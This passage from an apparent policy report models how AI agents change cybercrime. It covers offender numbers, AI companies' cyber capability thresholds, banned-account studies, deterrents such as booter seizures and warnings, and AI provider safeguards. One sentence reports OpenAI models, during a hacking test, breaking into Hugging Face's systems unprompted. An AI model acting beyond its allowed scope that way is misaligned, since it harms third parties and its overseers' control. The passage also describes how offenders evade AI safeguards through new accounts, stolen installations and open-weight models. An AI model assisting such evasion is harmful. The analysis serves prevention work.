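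Beginners could still add more than skilled offenders if enough of them took part. If a share *s* of the million unskilled people offend, they succeed 500,000 × *s* times a year, and 20 of those successes would have happened anyway. They add more than the skilled offenders' 12,000 when

$$500{,}000\,s - 20 > 12{,}000$$

which is when *s* is above about 2.4%. At that level there would be 24,000 beginners attacking organisations, more than all the country's earlier offenders put together.

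This threshold depends on the other assumptions. The Seoul ringleader broke into organisations about 16 times as fast after he started using agents. If every skilled offender sped up that much, the threshold would be 18%, but he was one unusually indiscriminate attacker, so 16 is probably far too high for a whole group. Assuming equal losses per victim is also generous to beginners. If a beginner's typical victim lost only a tenth as much as a skilled offender's, and skilled offenders only tripled their attempts, the threshold would be 24%.

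The example also leaves service buyers unchanged, which is implausible because people who already pay for attacks would probably try an agent. If agents raised buyers' success rate from 5% to 10%, buyers would add 5,000 successes, slightly more than all the beginners. Buyers have already decided to offend, so this estimate does not depend on how many law-abiding people start offending.

### How hardship and agents multiply

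Suppose that a recession doubles the share of unskilled people who offend. This adds 20 successes a year before agents and 5,000 with them. Hardship has the same effect on people's decisions in both cases, but before agents almost everyone it pushed into crime would have failed.

Doubling is an extreme assumption. European data suggest that a severe recession raises property crime by about 4%. If it raised the number of service buyers and unskilled offenders by the same 4%, it would add about 200 successes before agents and 400 with them. Hardship would still matter far less than the new tools, unless it affected fraud and hacking much more than theft.

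A few recruits from the technology industry could change this. With agents, a skilled offender in the example succeeds 18 times a year and a beginner 0.5 times. If 100 unemployed developers became skilled offenders, they would add 1,800 successes a year, as many as 3,600 people like Leon. Before agents, a skilled offender succeeded 300 times as often as a beginner, compared with 36 times as often now. That gap is still large enough that an analyst worried about lay-offs should pay more attention to which workers lose their jobs than to how many do.

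### The limit that cashing out sets

The 28,000 successes are break-ins, and the offenders still have to collect the money. Suppose criminals in the country can recruit 5,000 money mules a year, and each mule's account receives three payments before the bank closes it. The criminals can then cash out 15,000 attacks a year.

Before agents, there are only 11,020 successful break-ins, so the limit of 15,000 paid attacks has no effect. With agents there are 28,000, so 13,000 bring in nothing. Successful break-ins rise by 154%, while paid attacks rise by 36%.

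Who gets paid depends on who has contacts with the gangs that run the mules. If all offenders had an equal chance of finding a mule, beginners would cash out about 2,700 attacks. If the gangs served experienced offenders first, those offenders would use all 15,000 places and beginners would earn nothing. The experience of LockBit's affiliates and the Seoul ring suggests that earning nothing is common.

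The limit applies to criminals' income but not to all of the harm, because a hospital that loses its records has to rebuild its systems whether or not anyone pays. If money reaching the criminals made up half of a typical loss and repairs the other half, the 28,000 successes would do as much damage as 21,500 fully paid ones. Unpaid offenders may also give up, so the share who offend could fall in the second year, which a one-year estimate misses.

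Hardship also affects the limit, since gangs recruit mules among people who need money. If lay-offs raised the number of mules by a fifth, the country's criminals could cash out 18,000 attacks. Before agents, the extra mules would have had nothing to do, but with agents they would let criminals profit from 3,000 more attacks. So the recession could raise cybercrime even if nobody who lost a job carried out an attack.

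### Giving a range

The share of unskilled people who will offend is the least certain number in the example, because most of the evidence on AI concerns how well people perform when researchers ask them to attack something. The 3.7% of young Dutch people who admitted to a cyber-dependent offence includes anyone who had ever committed one, so the share who offend in any one year must be lower. For many of them, the offence was much less serious than breaking into an organisation.

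Errors in several numbers multiply as well. If the beginners' entry rate, attempts and success rate could each be three times too high or too low, their successes could be anywhere from 185 to 135,000. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but giving only the figure of 5,000 greatly overstates what anyone knows. A better report would give low, central and high estimates and identify the assumption that affects them most.

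The threat model should also list the evidence that would change the estimate. The customer list of a seized service is evidence about *s*, and the service's records may also show how many attacks each customer made, which is *a*. The LockBit database is much better evidence about *q* than a laboratory test because it covers real victims.

### What AI companies' thresholds measure

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies for their most advanced models. Such policies use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises extra precautions. In the threat model above, these thresholds mostly concern *q*, and sometimes *a*.

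OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber attacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

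Neither definition mentions who the attacker is. OpenAI's biological threshold does. A model reaches High there if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The difference probably reflects how much harm one successful attack can do. A single novice with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, so every new attacker matters, while most cyber attacks do limited damage and plenty of people can already commit them.

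The High threshold for cyber attacks corresponds most closely to the 12,000 extra successes by skilled offenders, because OpenAI says it is concerned that automation could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. The Critical threshold is more relevant to Leon than its wording suggests, since he could state a general goal as easily as an expert. But OpenAI set it with catastrophes in mind, such as one person hacking military or industrial systems.

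OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 5,000 successful attacks by beginners would each have to cause $40 million in damage to reach $200 billion. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms, but the thresholds were never meant to forecast ordinary crime, so news that a model has crossed a threshold is poor evidence of how many new offenders there will be.

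In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cyber attacks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The evaluation combined automated tests with expert-led assessments, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The evaluation OpenAI described did not measure what a beginner would do with the model, or how many beginners would want to use it for attacks.

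Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework by August, although its September assessment still used its 2025 thresholds. The rewrite followed an incident in which OpenAI's own models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke without instruction into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threat model made up of groups of people doesn't cover an attack like that, so the analyst would need to estimate it separately.

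OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A yearly count of those users, with some indication of how skilled they seemed, would be more useful for estimating entry into cybercrime than another test of the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no cyber threshold. It concerns the most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence, and its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic considers low-skill people, meaning individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. It recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more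 likely to cause a catastrophe. That recommendation nearly covers *s* as well as *q*, but it doesn't apply to cybercrime. Anthropic assesses cyber attacks under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published because Californian law requires one.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how one company checked such a threshold. Amazon tested the model with knowledge questions and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and its own security teams tried to get the model to write malware or find unknown flaws. The model scored higher on security knowledge than its predecessor but solved no more challenges. These are reasonable tests of ability and safeguards, but the human testers were professionals, so the results don't show how much the model would help someone like Leon.

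The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends something closer to a full threat model. It advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact, and then to look for the stages where AI would help most. Such scenarios would provide good estimates of *q* and *L* for one kind of attacker. The analyst would still need to estimate how many such attackers there are and how often they would try.

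### What banned accounts add

AI companies hold some evidence on real offenders. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

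Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that their activity is becoming riskier. The rising share of riskier accounts supports the second claim better than the first. They chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because these had enough detail to classify, so the total can't show how many offenders there are or whether that number is growing. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rising share. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times as likely to catch and classify a riskier account as a low-risk one, the share would have risen from 33% to 56% without any change in users' behavior.

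About 69% of the 832 users asked for help developing tools, mostly malware, and only 54 used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had a higher average score than users with any other purpose. More users of low and middling skill got help with live attacks in the second half of the year, and the example assumes this when it raises the beginners' success rate. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), so skill is becoming a poorer guide to which accounts are dangerous.

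The score adds its three parts, whereas the threat model multiplies its numbers. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want the score to draw attention to an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program. He has no intent, so multiplying would give him a zero. For an estimate of crimes, zero is right until he decides to use the program. Analysts therefore shouldn't treat a rise in these scores as a forecast of attacks.

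The models that offenders use are also a reason for caution about thresholds. Anthropic (2026) reports that in all but one of the misuse cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, people used its cheaper Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. This is partly because Anthropic restricted access to the strongest models, but much of the known misuse still happened well below the level of ability that worries companies most.

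### What governments forecast

Governments are more willing to name low-skill attackers. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It said AI makes attacks easier for novice cyber criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, particularly when they are gathering information or trying to get into a system. It did not estimate how many novices would use AI this way. The forecast therefore supports a higher *q*, and perhaps a higher *s*, without giving a value for either.

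In its second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the centre considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. Models improved faster than the centre expected. By December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest test network without human help, although the network had no defenders.

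The forecast was reasonable when the centre made it, but went out of date in about a year and a half. Anyone who uses an official assessment should check how recent its evidence about the models is, and update the success rates first, since those change fastest. The number of people who want to steal probably changes much more slowly.

### Errors that change the answer

The most tempting error is to assume that everyone who can attack will. Headlines claiming that anyone can now be a hacker amount to setting *s* at 100%, which in the example would give 500,000 successes by beginners, a hundred times the estimate. Almost anyone could shoplift, but most people don't. The million unskilled people in the example have already been narrowed to those who would like the money.

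The opposite error is to ignore skilled offenders, which is common because a teenager with a chatbot makes a better story than a professional who works faster. Dropping the first row of the example would remove almost two-thirds of the successes. An AI company could make the same mistake if it designed its tests around novices and found little uplift, as RAND did with the chatbots of 2025, while experienced offenders used the same model to attack three times as many targets.

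Police reports are a poor measure of how much crime occurs. Only 15 of more than 90 victims in the Seoul case had complained to the police, about one in six. If victims in the example reported at that rate, police would receive about 1,840 reports before agents and 4,670 with them. If news about AI attacks then made victims twice as likely to complain, police would receive 9,330 reports, five times as many as before agents, although successful attacks had risen only two and a half times. An analyst would need to repeat the same survey of victims to separate the rise in successful attacks from the rise in reporting.

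Organisations can also use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Suppose that half the organisations in the example use this period to repair everything an agent could exploit. If attackers choose targets at random, successes fall from 28,000 to 14,000. But agents can check thousands of websites cheaply, and if attackers use them to find the organisations that have done nothing, successes may stay close to 28,000. In 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre expected a similar divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that don't.

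The safeguards on an AI company's models affect only the people who need that company's models. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, and if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, they will match it between January and April 2027.

Suppose that safeguards on a new closed model keep out three-quarters of the beginners who would otherwise use it, so that beginners carry out 1,250 successful attacks a year instead of 5,000. If an open-weight model of the same ability appears after six months and all the excluded beginners switch to it, there will be 3,125 successful attacks in the first year. The safeguards will have prevented 1,875 attacks, half as many as a forecast that ignored open-weight models would predict, and after that they will prevent none with models of that ability.

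Some beginners won't switch to an open-weight model, because a large one needs expensive hardware or rented computing, and a company that rents out computing can refuse customers. Skilled offenders will get round these obstacles more easily, so the delay is probably shortest for the group that does the most damage. An analyst should date every estimate of what safeguards prevent and redo it when the next open-weight model appears.

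## Choosing deterrents and testing whether they work

Deterrence aims to reduce the number of attackers through the threat of punishment, and its effect depends on how certain, quick and severe people expect that punishment to be. Police, governments and AI companies can also make a crime harder to commit or offer people something lawful to do instead.

### Why punishment rarely seems certain

Becker's condition multiplies the chance of conviction by the cost of a conviction, so raising either should deter someone who is indifferent to risk. Leon, who has lost his shifts, can gain £500 from fake tickets but would give up £80 from odd jobs. He will offend unless the expected punishment exceeds £420. The government could deter him by raising the chance of conviction from 1% to just over 2.1%, or the cost of a conviction from £20,000 to just over £42,000.

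Offenders don't seem to treat the certainty and severity of punishment as equal. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) reviews deterrence research and reports that greater certainty of punishment deters crime, while longer sentences do not and may even increase it. Becker's explanation for the difference was that offenders tend to like risk. It may also be that someone with no savings doesn't find losing £42,000 twice as frightening as losing £20,000.

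Delays between arrest and sentencing also weaken the threat of punishment. In October 2016, police arrested two 19-year-olds accused of running the booter LizardStresser, and an American court sentenced one of them in March 2018. A customer who was 16 when he read about the arrests could have been 18 by the time he read about any punishment.

The chance of arrest is very low for people who only buy attacks. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) quotes Europol's figures for a week of action against booters in April 2026. Police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to users, obtained 25 search warrants and arrested four people, which is about one arrest for every 19,000 warnings. If Leon thought his chance of arrest was the same, the expected punishment for attacking his rival would be about £1. His real chance could be lower, because the four may have run booters rather than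 bought attacks, or higher, because police may arrest more people later.

People who attack repeatedly can face a high risk of arrest even when the risk per attack is low. Police arrested three suspects over almost 1,000 KillSec attacks, and if only a handful of people carried out those attacks, each of them ran a high risk of arrest.

Booter customers avoid punishment mainly because police don't pursue them. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) recorded visits to a large group of booter websites after police seized them in 2022. Only about 2% of the visits came through a public service that hides the visitor's IP address. Police tend to leave customers alone because they believe many of them are children and consider prevention more appropriate than prosecution.

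### What each kind of offender has to lose

A curious teenager may not know that renting an attack is illegal, or may think nobody cares. He would learn otherwise from a warning, and he has parents and a future career to worry about. Money plays little part in his decision, so a better-paid Saturday job probably wouldn't change it.

Someone who commits fraud because he is short of money already knows it is wrong. He is more likely to respond to lawful income, or to a bank that stops him collecting what he steals. Leon belongs to both groups. A letter about the Computer Misuse Act might stop him from attacking his rival, but he would learn nothing new from it about selling fake tickets.

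Service buyers depend on their suppliers, so police and payment companies can stop many of them by acting against a few sellers. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy studied the booter vDOS after PayPal closed accounts linked to it. Only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Paying in Bitcoin is not difficult, so a small inconvenience seems to put off many people who would not build an attack themselves. However, vDOS was probably still profitable.

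Skilled professionals know the law, hide better and may live where police will not arrest them. But they depend on their partners' trust, which police can damage. After the operation against LockBit, fewer affiliates received ransoms even though the group had made joining easier.

### Seizing booters

The longest series of tests concerns booters, because researchers can count denial-of-service attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks using honeypots, decoy machines that look like the servers booters misuse. It estimated how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and the upward trend, and found five periods when the count was significantly lower than expected.

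| Event before the fall | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentenced a man over vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seized Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentenced one of the creators of Mirai, software for hijacking devices (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
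| The FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest-lasting effect followed a phone call from an FBI agent to the owner of HackForums. Newcomers could find and compare services in the forum's booter section, so closing it removed the contact that a beginner needs.

The evidence that sentencing reduces attacks is weaker than it looks in the table. Collier and colleagues found the falls first and then matched them to events, so events with no fall afterwards do not appear in the table. Significant falls followed only two of the six sentencings on their timeline. They also think other events may have contributed to the fall after the Mirai sentencing. Seizures can have side effects. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks after the Webstresser operation, probably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led it.

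*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the effect of the December 2018 seizures using different data, from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly reopened at a new address.

Police then tried a much larger operation, seizing 49 domains in December 2022, which took about half of the working booters offline, and another 13 in May 2023. Vu and colleagues measured the effect with two sets of honeypots, attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that booters publish about themselves. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, but they still found that the effect was short-lived.

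After the first seizures, attacks fell by 20% to 40%, according to the study's summary, and recovered within about six weeks. Estimates from the statistical model range more widely, from about 13% in the booters' own totals to 43% in one set of honeypots. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, because two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing. The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect on attacks.

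The study measured displacement, which is when offenders move to another tool, target or place instead of stopping. Of the 48 booters that police seized first, 25 came back, half within 19 hours, but their new sites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway, so customers had probably found other booters. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites had visited more than one of them, which suggests many users already knew an alternative.

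Neither study could track customers who switched from booters to fraud. A change of method can also look like a fall in crime. In 2019 the booters' own totals kept growing while the honeypots recorded a flatter trend, and Collier and colleagues think booters had moved to kinds of attack that honeypots do not detect.

A short-lived drop in attacks can still be worthwhile. In one set of honeypots, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000. Six weeks at the lower level would mean about 120,000 fewer attacks, though part of that drop was due to Christmas. It is less clear whether police can repeat the effect. Nine of the 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 had already lost a domain in December 2022, and all 11 returned. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may remove only the less committed operators, in which case each new round would achieve less.

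### Warning people before they attack

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts said that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, and did not start growing again until about August. Attacks on American targets kept rising during the campaign. Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new users out, and that the earlier growth had come from new users rather than from existing ones attacking more often. That would be good evidence that cheap services bring in new people, but it rests on a single comparison of two countries.

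The result did not clearly repeat elsewhere. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven police campaigns in six European countries and compared each country with similar ones that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the campaign in Portugal and rose by 30% during one in the Netherlands.

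But the study would probably have missed a modest effect, because it counted attacks by the victim's country and many attackers live elsewhere. In the records of one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If adverts had stopped a fifth of Dutch customers, attacks on the Netherlands would have fallen by about 10%. The five estimates that were not significant ranged from a 27% fall to a 14% rise, so a 10% fall would not have stood out.

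The British campaign may also have worked because police were visiting suspects at the same time. Teenagers in Britain might have known someone the police had visited, which may have made the adverts more believable there. Adverts also depend on the company that shows them. Google ended the Norwegian campaign early because it judged that the police account had broken its rules.

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered, so the police response was almost immediate. The sites received about 7,000 visits over two months but were mostly inactive after about a week. They may have had a longer effect on trust. Vu and colleagues found forum members warning one another about police traps and showing more fear of arrest than five years earlier, although there were few such posts.

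Warnings to people already committing a crime have had mixed results. In experiments that Moneva and Leukfeldt review, banners on decoy computers did not reduce the number of break-ins, although some shortened them. Critics point out that many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which the threat of prison cannot deter. In another experiment, some warning messages halved visits to a site for "barely legal" pornography.

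The test closest to Leon's ticket fraud is *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages Sent to Active Romance Fraudsters* (2020), a randomised experiment by email. Fraudsters who received a deterrent message replied less often and more briefly than those who received other messages. But a fraudster who abandons one conversation can start another, so fewer replies to researchers may not mean fewer victims.

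### Letters, visits and lawful hacking

British police also warn people directly, by sending letters, visiting them at home and inviting some to a day-long workshop with a parent. Bada and colleagues surveyed people who had received one of these interventions between 2018 and early 2020. Respondents reported less offending after the police contacted them, but workshop attendees did not report significantly less than those who had received only a visit or letter.

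Only 23 of the 182 people invited took part, and 12 of the 23 had attended a workshop. A comparison of 12 people with 11 could detect only a very large difference. People who were still offending also had good reason to ignore a letter forwarded by the National Crime Agency. The fall in offending is also hard to interpret, because police usually meet people when they are most active, and many would have slowed down anyway. The workshops may still be useful, since the people who attended valued the advice about careers and lawful ways to use their skills.

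The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Choices* programme, which regional and local police teams deliver, tries to turn such advice into a lawful alternative. In its 2026 evaluation, the agency reported that 13.8% of referred people had a later proven offence, and compared this with a national reoffending rate of about 29%. The comparison favours the programme because the national figure covers people already convicted or cautioned, while a teacher can refer a child with no criminal record. The agency does not claim that the programme caused the difference.

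For computer misuse, the agency compared its 0.58% rate with a survey in which 1.14% of British teenagers admitted to persistently offending online. But the agency counted only what police could prove, which is far less than what teenagers admit. The agency's margin of error, 0.3% to 1.3%, also includes 1.14%.

The programme may work better for people who offend out of curiosity than for those who offend out of financial need. Of 15 people with an earlier offence of fraud by false representation, six (40%) reoffended, compared with 13.4% of everyone else. The numbers are small, but they fit the view of the agency's officers that people who offend for money need something different. The agency suggests a separate track for them that would include supervised ways of earning money lawfully.

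The Netherlands has a more intensive scheme called Hack_Right. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers*, by Schiks, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, explains that it places young first offenders in organisations that teach them ethical hacking of the kind penetration testers do. The evaluation relied on documents and interviews and concluded that the scheme's theoretical basis needed more work. According to The Hague University of Applied Sciences, there had been 14 pilot programmes, and the researchers interviewed 28 people. Researchers can learn from this how the scheme runs, but not whether it reduces reoffending.

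Both schemes are based on the idea that lawful computer work will replace the crime. The Dutch registers give this little support, because people were no less likely to become cybercrime suspects in years when they worked in IT. The promise of a career is also less convincing when companies are hiring fewer young programmers. A placement might still work by giving a teenager supervision and respected colleagues, even if no job follows.

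### A trial that police could run

A randomised trial would deal with many of these problems, but the Cyber Choices programme is too small for a trial that measures computer misuse. If the programme halved the rate of proven offences from 1.14% to 0.57%, a trial would need about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would include roughly eight times as many people as the evaluation covered over more than seven years.

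Warnings to booter customers are much easier to test because police send so many. The next time police seize a customer list, they could randomly choose which customers to warn immediately and which to warn six months later. They could then check which email addresses appear in the next database they seize. If 2% of the unwarned customers reappeared within those six months and a warning cut this to 1.6%, the trial would need about 17,300 people in each group. That is well within reach, since police warned 75,000 people in April 2026.

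Customers who changed their email address or turned to fraud would wrongly appear to have stopped. Police could reduce this error by also comparing the two groups' later arrests for any crime. A delay would leave some people unwarned for six months, but most booter customers receive no warning.

Researchers plan more field experiments in a project listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. It will combine them with interviews and police data to study how people get into cybercrime and out of it. According to the project's summary, the existing evidence on what leads people into cybercrime is often incomplete, weak and fragmented.

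### Whether jobs or income support would help

The evidence that jobs or benefits reduce cybercrime comes mostly from studies of other crime. Theft rises less with unemployment in European countries that spend more on unemployed people, and online fraud may follow the same pattern. The most direct evidence is the Dutch finding on jobs outside IT, which was too uncertain to show an effect on cybercrime and did not cover benefits.

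A job and a benefit would also affect Leon differently. A full week at the warehouse would leave him less time for ticket fraud. He could sell fake tickets while collecting a benefit, so the benefit would deter him only if he no longer needed the money from fraud or was afraid of losing his payments.

The cost of preventing cybercrime by paying people depends on how well a government can identify those who would otherwise offend. In the invented threat model, a million unskilled people would like the money from cybercrime, and those who offend carry out 5,000 successful attacks a year between them, using AI agents. Paying all million people £100 a month would cost £1.2 billion a year. If the payments halved the number of successful attacks, each attack prevented would cost £480,000. Governments have much better reasons to support people who are out of work, so preventing cybercrime is at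 most a small extra benefit.

Jobs for unemployed developers would be better value, since each skilled offender does far more damage. Suppose a country has 10,000 unemployed developers, one in 100 of whom would otherwise become a skilled offender, and a subsidised job costs £20,000 a year. Employing all 10,000 would cost £200 million and prevent 1,800 attacks, or about £111,000 per attack. Employing only the 100 who would otherwise offend would reduce that to about £1,100, but nobody knows how to identify them.

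Lawful work may also be more attractive after police have made crime less attractive. Vu and colleagues found messages from booter operators who had decided to quit after the seizures. In one, an operator called the income risky and unsustainable. Another message, five months after the first seizures, offered programming work at low prices. A government that wants to reduce cybercrime by offering jobs could therefore start with people whose services police have just closed.

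### AI providers as a point of control

An AI company can see a request while someone is still preparing a crime and respond within seconds. A ban is therefore quick, and fairly certain if the company's monitoring is good, but it is mild. A banned user who can open another account with a new email address loses little more than the subscription fee. An identity check would make the ban more serious, because the user would need someone else's documents to return. The check would also leave a record that police could follow.

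A refusal adds effort without threatening anyone, and Hughes and colleagues found that this effort made large-scale misuse hard to sustain. A refusal could also carry a warning, which the person would always see at the moment they ask for help. By contrast, Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that someone may see a police advert weeks before an offence or only seconds before it.

AI companies could test this more easily than police can. When a model refuses to help with an attack, the company could choose at random whether to add a sentence about the law and a link to legal hacking practice, then compare how many people in each group ask again. The company would not see who switched to another provider, so the test would measure the message's effect on repeated requests to its own model, not on crime.

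The harder problem is that lawful security workers ask for much the same help as criminals. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a model for help with hacking, and 1,000 of them intend a crime. A filter stops 90% of the criminals and mistakenly stops 5% of everyone else. It blocks 900 criminals and 4,950 lawful users, so about 85% of the people it refuses intend no crime. A stricter filter would catch a few more criminals but probably annoy thousands more professionals, who might then move to a model with weaker safeguards.

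Versions restricted to approved users are meant to reduce the number of lawful users who are wrongly blocked. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In the example above, if 80% of the lawful users worked for approved organisations and moved to the restricted version, the filter would wrongly block 990 people instead of 4,950.

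The remaining 990 would include students, freelancers and hobbyists. Some would be the technically curious teenagers whom Cyber Choices wants to encourage, and they cannot apply as cybersecurity companies. If a model refuses to teach them on a practice system, they may go to a forum, where members also offer excuses for offending. Providers could reduce this problem by allowing help with recognised practice sites, though they would have to check that the target was one.

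Approval also does not guarantee good behaviour. The ringleader in Seoul had worked for a security company for three years and might have qualified for a restricted model through his employer during that time. The man in Ethiopia used stolen AI installations, so checking the rightful owners' identities would not have stopped him. Providers therefore have to monitor approved accounts and limit the damage a single stolen account could cause.

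All of these controls become less effective when an open-weight model catches up, so a company should assume that a safeguard's benefit will last months, while its burden on lawful users will last as long as the safeguard stays in place. Some restrictions will stop being worthwhile on older models while they are still worthwhile on the newest.

### Matching measures to offenders

The table compares the measures by the group they suit best.

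| Measure | Group | Evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing booters | Service buyers | Attacks fell by about a third in 2018 for ten weeks and by 20% to 40% in 2022 for six; the 2023 seizures had no clear effect | Customers find another booter |
| Closing a marketplace or payment route | Service buyers | Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section; 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers moved to Bitcoin | Sellers move to private channels and other payments |
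| Search adverts | Curious teenagers | Growth stopped in Britain for seven or eight months; five of seven later campaigns had no clear effect | People who hear about a booter from friends never see the advert |
| Letters, visits and workshops | Curious teenagers | A survey with 23 respondents; no randomised trial | Police warn people who would have stopped anyway |
| Placements in lawful security work | Young people with technical skills | Interviews about 14 Dutch pilots; low reoffending in Britain but no comparison group | It offers little to someone who needs money now |
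| Warning messages to active fraudsters | Fraudsters short of money | One randomised experiment: fewer and shorter replies | Fraudsters turn to another victim |
| Jobs and income support | Fraudsters short of money, unemployed developers | Mostly borrowed from research on theft | Most of the money goes to people who would never have offended |
| Arrests and sentences | Skilled professionals | Significant falls in booter attacks followed two of six sentencings | Offenders live where police cannot reach them |
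| Refusals and bans by AI providers | Beginners | Forum members complained that safeguards cost them effort; no count of crimes prevented | Users switch to open-weight models or stolen accounts |
| Restricted versions of AI models | Beginners, and skilled offenders without approval | Known cases of misuse mostly involved less capable models; no direct test | An approved user misuses the model or loses control of the account |
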